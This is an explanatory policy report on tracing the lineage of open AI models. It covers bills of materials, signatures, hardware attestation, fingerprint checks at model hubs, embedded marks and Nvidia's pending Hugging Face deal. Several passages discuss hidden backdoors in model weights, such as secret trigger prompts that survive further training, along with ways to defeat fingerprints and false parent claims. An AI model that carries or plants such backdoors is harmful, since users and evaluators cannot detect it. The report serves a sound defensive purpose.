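There is a reasonable case for rules based on the publisher's country. The publisher is usually known, while the record of a model's ancestry is often incomplete. A government may also be able to compel a company under its jurisdiction to insert a flaw or hand over data. Testing can't reliably rule out a hidden backdoor, so a cautious buyer may prefer to avoid the developer. The concern about inherited behaviour also has some basis, since Webster notes that Chinese models have a degree of political discipline built into their weights.

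Chang and colleagues object that the publisher's country is a poor proxy for what a model depends on. An American label can hide a foreign parent, as when Nvidia builds Nemotron models on Qwen's weights. A rule against Chinese publishers would let these models through while blocking an unmodified copy of Qwen on a server that Alibaba can't reach. In their account, the facts a regulator needs depend on the risk:

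| Concern | Facts needed |
|---|---|
| Foreign access to data, or interruption of service | Who hosts the model, receives its data and can update it |
| Inherited flaws or behaviour | Weight lineage, training influence and test results |
| Dependence on a supplier | Which upstream models, data and licences are essential, and what could replace them |
| Sanctions, purchasing preferences or industrial policy | Who published the model and where that company is based |

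Restricting models by their publisher's country directly addresses only the last concern. But banning any model with a Chinese ancestor instead would exclude many of Nvidia's models, whether or not they had inherited a flaw, and would reward developers who didn't disclose the parent model. Chang and colleagues don't recommend any particular restriction.

They also have a commercial interest in the argument. Two of the four work at Cisco and two at VAIL, and each company supplied its own fingerprinting tool for the study. The four suggest that purchasers could require a list of a model's components and combine it with technical verification, which would create demand for such tools. Cisco gives its tool away but sells AI security products. But the central objection doesn't depend on the tools, because Nvidia itself names Qwen as the parent of these models in its documentation. The commercial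 interest is more of a reason for caution about how much verification purchasers need to buy.

A regulator can still use the publisher's country to work out where to send a legal demand, which sanctions apply and which government could put pressure on the publisher. The country also affects future supply. A company that builds on Qwen can keep the weights it has already downloaded, but if Beijing stopped Alibaba from releasing new ones, the company would have to maintain the old model itself or switch to another base model.

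## Records that travel with the model

A company that buys a product built on Elm can ask the seller to list the models behind it. The list is useful only if the buyer's software can read it and the buyer has some reason to trust it. Cybersecurity agencies are adapting the software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable list of a program's components, for this purpose. Other proposals would make false or missing entries harder to get away with, for example by having developers sign their files or the hub check each upload.

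### Bills of materials

Software companies mostly exchange these lists in two formats, SPDX and CycloneDX. According to Friedman and Leiserson (2026), in *Driving AI Transparency*, a policy memo from the Institute for Security and Technology, the maintainers of both have begun to add support for AI models. CycloneDX treats a model as a component with its own type, and its parents go in a section called "pedigree". An entry for Briar could look like this:

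```
{
  "type": "machine-learning-model",
  "name": "Briar",
  "version": "1.0",
  "hashes": [{ "alg": "SHA-256", "content": "9f2c..." }],
  "pedigree": {
    "ancestors": [{
      "type": "machine-learning-model",
      "name": "Aspen",
      "version": "1.0",
      "hashes": [{ "alg": "SHA-256", "content": "41ab..." }]
    }],
    "notes": "Full fine-tuning on medical text"
  }
}
```

SPDX records the same fact as a "descendantOf" relationship from Briar's entry to Aspen's. Its AI profile, the part of the format for models, also has a free-text field about training.

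The most useful addition is the hash, a short string calculated from a file's contents (abbreviated in the example). Unlike the base_model field, a hash identifies the exact version of Aspen that the hospital used, even if Aspen's owner later replaces the files.

Government guidance is less specific about parent models. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a list of recommended fields for AI systems. *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (BSI, 2025), issued through Germany's cybersecurity office, was the concept paper that preceded it. The list has 50 fields in seven groups, although Friedman and Leiserson count 48, and none is specifically for the parent. The "Model description" field covers lineage along with capabilities, known limitations and other topics, so a developer could fill it in without mentioning a parent. A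 separate field for relationships between components can record that one is "largely derived" from another.

The G7 list covers training influence better. It gives models used for distillation as an example of a predecessor, and it has a field for the tools that label or filter a dataset. A bill of materials for SmolLM3 could therefore include the classifier that selected FineMath's pages, which the EU's public summary may omit. Documenting the Llama ratings used to train that classifier would require a separate bill of materials for the classifier.

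CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, published *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* with partner agencies in July 2026. It covers all software, including AI, and adds fields for each component's hash and licence and for the SBOM author's signature. It also includes a rule that authors should state explicitly when they don't know something. For model lineage, that rule would remove the ambiguity of a blank parent field.

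Neither document is binding. Friedman and Leiserson object that the G7 list therefore sets no minimum, and that some of its fields, such as "security controls", are too open-ended for companies to fill in consistently. They warn that without an agreed minimum, some companies will collect too little and others will pay for data that does little to reduce risk.

There is limited evidence that organizations have adopted bills of materials for AI. Friedman and Leiserson mention at least two open-source projects that generate them, several companies that sell the service, and more than one major contractor that says it already uses them internally. For ordinary software, they cite a tracker with 88 related standards and regulations. Some demand may come from the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which requires manufacturers of products with digital elements to include a software bill of materials in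 their technical documentation.

Most of the work falls to the developer who writes the bill, and it grows with each undocumented ancestor. A dishonest developer can leave out the ancestors or name a false one, since software can check an entry's format but not whether it is true. However, the G7 list treats the bill's author and the model's producer as separate roles, so a security company could write its own bill for Elm, using evidence from the weights.

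### What a signature proves

Signing lets a user check who published a file and whether anyone has changed it since. The main specification for models comes from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). Staff from Google, Nvidia and the security company HiddenLayer announced the first full release of the software in April 2025, in Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025), *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*. The signature format followed in June, and Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe how it works:

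1. **Hash the files.** SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number. Changing a single weight gives a completely different number, and nobody knows how to construct a second file with the same one.
2. **List the hashes.** The program writes a manifest, a list with the path and hash of every file, including the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer.
3. **Sign the list.** The program uses a private key, which only the signer has, to calculate a signature over the whole manifest.
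4. **Publish the signature.** The manifest and signature go into a separate file, so the model itself stays the same.
5. **Check it.** The user's program hashes the downloaded files, compares the results with the manifest, and tests the signature with the matching public key.

Signers can use a company certificate, their own key pair, or Sigstore, a free service that spares them from looking after a key. The signer logs in to Sigstore through an existing account. The service certifies that a temporary key belongs to that account and records the signature in a public log. The user has to specify whose signature to expect, as the sample commands in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* show. Otherwise, an impostor could replace Briar's files and sign the replacements under another name.

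A valid signature proves that someone with access to a particular key or account vouched for these exact files, but not that what they wrote about the model is true. If the uploader of Elm writes "trained from scratch" on the model card and signs the whole folder, the check will succeed even if the claim is false. The signature would still be useful in a later dispute, because the uploader couldn't quietly edit the card and then deny having made the claim.

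A signature also doesn't carry over to descendants. Rounding Dogwood's weights changes every weight file, so Elm has new hashes and needs its own signature. To connect the two, Elm's signed bill of materials would have to contain Dogwood's hash. Dogwood's bill would contain the hashes of Briar and Cedar, and a reader could follow the chain to Aspen even if someone had renamed the repositories. Each link depends on the honesty of the child model's developer, because anyone can copy Aspen's public hash into the bill for an unrelated model.

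The signature format has room for extra information such as training data and hardware, but in June 2025 Maruseac and colleagues listed support for it as still to come. They called the specification "ready for adoption today". The software appears less settled, since Sigstore's October release, *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), was still labelled alpha, an early stage of development.

Signing is easy for a developer, since it takes one command and enough time for the software to read the files once. Users have to check the signature for it to protect them. As long as most models are unsigned, a developer who doesn't sign arouses no suspicion.

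### Evidence from the training run

A signed claim would be more convincing if it came from the computer that did the training instead of the developer. An attestation for Briar could contain the following:

```
program    training script     77c0...
input      Aspen's weights     41ab...
input      medical dataset     d3e9...
output     Briar's weights     9f2c...
signature  from a key built into the processor
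```

Some processors can run a program in a protected area that even the computer's owner can't tamper with. The processor hashes the program and signs the result with a key that the manufacturer installed. If the training program hashes its own inputs and outputs, and the signed statement includes those hashes, the statement links Briar's file to Aspen's. To forge that statement, the hospital would have to break the processor's protection or obtain the manufacturer's key.

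Attestation could settle disputes that weight comparisons can't. A company that claims to have trained a national model from scratch could attest that its run began with random weights. But every stage of training would need an attestation. Otherwise, a dishonest developer could fine-tune Aspen on an ordinary machine, load the result into the protected machine as an unnamed checkpoint, and get a truthful record that covers only the final stage.

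Researchers have shown parts of this working. In 2025, Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller built a prototype called Atlas, which combines secure hardware with public logs, and tried it on two example pipelines. The slowdown from secure hardware can be small. In a 2024 benchmark of Nvidia's H100, the company Phala measured it at under 7% for most typical language model requests. Pretraining is a harder case because thousands of chips constantly exchange data, and the system has to protect those connections too.

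A purely mathematical proof would remove the need to trust the hardware, but it would require far more computation. In 2024, Abbaszadeh and colleagues presented Kaizen, a system for proving that a developer carried out each training step correctly. For an image classifier with 10 million weights, each step took about 15 minutes to prove. At that rate, 10,000 steps would take 104 days, and an eight-billion-parameter language model has 800 times as many weights.

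Quantization and merging usually follow a fixed procedure with no randomness, so they may need neither method. A developer can publish the exact command, the software version and the parents' hashes, and anyone with the parents can then repeat the operation and check that the output hash matches. This would make Elm's link to Dogwood easy to verify. Briar's link to Aspen would still be difficult to verify because fine-tuning rarely produces identical weights twice.

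The tools for routine use are still at an early stage. *Signing ML Artifacts*, a guide from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, describes signed provenance attestations as a goal for future releases of the OpenSSF software. A draft by Sharif, submitted to the internet standards body IETF, proposes attestations for training data, weights and deployed models. The draft is an individual proposal, not an agreed standard.

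Developers have to pay for attestation themselves and have little reason to do so unless a buyer insists. A developer who wants to hide a parent model can train on ordinary hardware, and nobody can infer anything from the missing attestation.

### Checks at the hub

The simplest way for a hub to change the default is to require every uploader to answer a question about parent models before publishing. The form would need options for "trained from random weights" and "unknown", since some uploaders would invent an answer if they had to name a parent. In the simulations of platform rules described earlier, mandatory declaration was the most effective rule, provided it covered nearly all models.

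Filling in the parent field would take a few seconds per upload and would prevent many omissions, since most seem to come from neglect. A developer who wants to hide a parent could still select "trained from random weights", but this is better than a blank field because others can test a false statement.

The hub could do some of the testing itself by comparing fingerprints. Bin Adil and Aamir's modelDNA takes about two minutes per model. At the rate of 27,311 new models a week that Chen and colleagues measured in 2025, checking every upload would take:

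27,311 × 2 minutes ≈ 910 machine-hours a week

Six ordinary machines could do that. A compressed fingerprint takes up about 1.5 megabytes, according to Bin Adil and Aamir, so fingerprints for three million models would need 4.5 terabytes, which fits on one large hard drive. These estimates are generous, since the tool can't read every kind of model on the hub.

Existing databases are far smaller than that. modelDNA's covers 37 base models, and Cisco released its Model Provenance Kit with fingerprints of about 150 base models from more than 45 families. A search of either could show that Elm belongs to Aspen's family, but it would not find Dogwood, because Dogwood isn't a base model. To verify an immediate parent, the hub would have to keep fingerprints of ordinary uploads too.

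The number of comparisons also matters. If the hub compares each upload only with its declared parent, there is one comparison and little risk of a false alarm. But 19,879 of those weekly uploads named no parent. Suppose the hub compared each of them with 150 base models, and one comparison in 10,000 gave a false match:

19,879 × 150 / 10,000 ≈ 298 false matches a week

Publicly labeling each of these would wrongly accuse hundreds of developers every week. It would be safer for the hub to ask the uploader privately and suggest the likely parent. Bin Adil and Aamir take similar care with their tool, which reports an inconsistency only if the uploader has explicitly named a parent and the weights contradict that claim with high confidence. The tool treats a blank field as missing information, not as a false claim.

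Fingerprints won't stop a skilled and determined developer. Bin Adil and Aamir cite attacks that defeated fingerprints previously thought robust, and they don't claim their own tool can resist every adversary. Upload checks would mostly catch mistakes and careless lies, such as a renamed copy whose uploader claims to have trained it from scratch. The checks would also miss training influence.

A registry would keep the records separately from the model files. In 2024, *Mitigating Downstream Model Risks via Model Provenance* proposed a shared repository of machine-readable model records with explicit links between upstream and downstream models. A record for Briar could reuse most of Aspen's and add only what the hospital changed, which would save work and reduce copying errors. The records would have version numbers, and software would turn them into readable documents. A registry independent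 of the hub could also preserve links after a user deleted a model's repository.

The proposal came with a proof of concept, but it depends on model developers and the major hubs adopting the format, and on somebody keeping the records up to date. Choksi, Mandel and Benthall examined 1,122,334 models on the Hugging Face Hub for *The Brief and Wondrous Life of Open Models* (2025) and found that only 94,997 (8.5%) had any comments or proposed changes. They argue that communities maintain open-source software, whereas developers typically release a model once and rarely update it. Most models would therefore have nobody except the original uploader to correct a wrong entry, which is a good reason to collect the information at upload.

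### Marks embedded in the weights

The developer of a parent model can also prepare for descendants that don't name it. Before releasing Aspen, the laboratory could train it to answer a few secret, meaningless prompts with particular words. If Elm gives the same answers to those prompts, the laboratory has evidence that Elm descends from Aspen. Bin Adil and Aamir mention two methods of this kind, instructional fingerprinting and Chain & Hash, but leave them out of their tool because the tool examines models whose owners may not have planted such answers.

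Suppose the laboratory uses ten prompts and picks each answer at random from 256 words. An unrelated model would have about a 1 in 256 chance of giving the right answer to any one prompt. There are 120 ways to choose three prompts out of ten, so the chance of at least three matches is approximately:

120 × (1/256)³ ≈ 0.000007

The laboratory would have strong evidence even if later training erased seven of the ten answers. It would also need to show that it didn't pick the prompts afterwards to fit Elm's behaviour. It could do this by publishing a hash of the full list when it releases Aspen and revealing the list only in a dispute.

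Whether a mark survives depends on how the developer made it. In 2024, Cong and colleagues tested two methods on merged models. A watermark written directly into the weights during quantization didn't survive merging, but secret prompts with fixed answers, trained into the model, did. The second result fits the evidence that backdoors can survive further training, since such a prompt is technically a backdoor. A safety evaluator who discovers one therefore can't easily tell whether it is a harmless mark or part of an attack. Anyone who learns the prompts can also try to train the answers away.

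Unlike a bill of materials, a mark can expose a modifier who lies or says nothing. But it works only if the parent's developer plants it before release, pays for the extra training, and keeps the prompts secret. Aspen's mark also wouldn't show whether Elm came directly from Aspen or through Briar. Because developers have reason to keep marks secret, outsiders can't count how many models have them.

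### Burden, anonymity and control of the hub

The strongest practical objection is the burden on hobbyists. A company can assign someone to complete a 50-field bill of materials, but a student uploading an adapter may give up or go to another hub. The makers of training, merging and quantization software could take on most of the work instead, since their programs have to load the parent model anyway and can record its name and hash. Hubs could also require only the parent and the operation for every model, and ask for more once a model becomes popular. Exempting unpopular models altogether would be a mistake, because if one model has no record of its parent, nobody can trace the earlier ancestors of the models derived from it.

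Some developers have good reasons to stay anonymous, and Sigstore's public log would permanently link an account to a model. But developers can name a parent model without giving their real names, and the OpenSSF format also accepts keys with no identity attached. A buyer can use such a key to confirm that the same unknown person published Briar and its update, but still wouldn't know whom to hold responsible if Briar's stated parent turned out to be false.

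Control by a single platform is a harder problem. A hub that required declarations and checked them would in effect decide what counts as derivation and whose claims to believe, and the largest hub may soon belong to a company that also develops models. On September 3, 2026, Nvidia announced an agreement to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. In the announcement, *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Nvidia's chief executive, Huang (2026), describes the company as the largest contributor of open models and data to the hub, with more than 500 models. Some of Nvidia's Nemotron models are derived from Qwen models, so Nvidia would be enforcing lineage rules on its own models as well as its competitors'.

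Concerns about neutrality were growing before the companies confirmed the deal, as TechSpot's *Nvidia closes in on $12.9 billion Hugging Face acquisition* (2026) reported in August. Huang promised that Hugging Face would "remain an open platform for the entire AI ecosystem" and continue to support open models "from every model builder". Developers could choose their software, cloud provider and chips, and would not have to use Nvidia's hardware. The announcement contains no commitments about upload rules, parent declarations or lineage disputes.

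Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face isn't complete. On October 28, Reuters reported that the US Justice Department was asking whether the deal would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and use Hugging Face to harm rivals (Stan, 2026, *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*). On December 4, *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that the companies still expected to finish in the first half of 2027 if regulators approve.

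Nvidia's ownership could also speed up adoption. Two of the four people who presented the OpenSSF signing format work there, and Huang says the company can help improve the hub's safety and model evaluation. Open formats limit how much users have to trust the owner, because they can check a signature or compare published fingerprints without the hub's help. But only the hub can block an upload or put a warning on its page. If it starts doing so based on lineage, developers will need a way to appeal to someone outside Nvidia.
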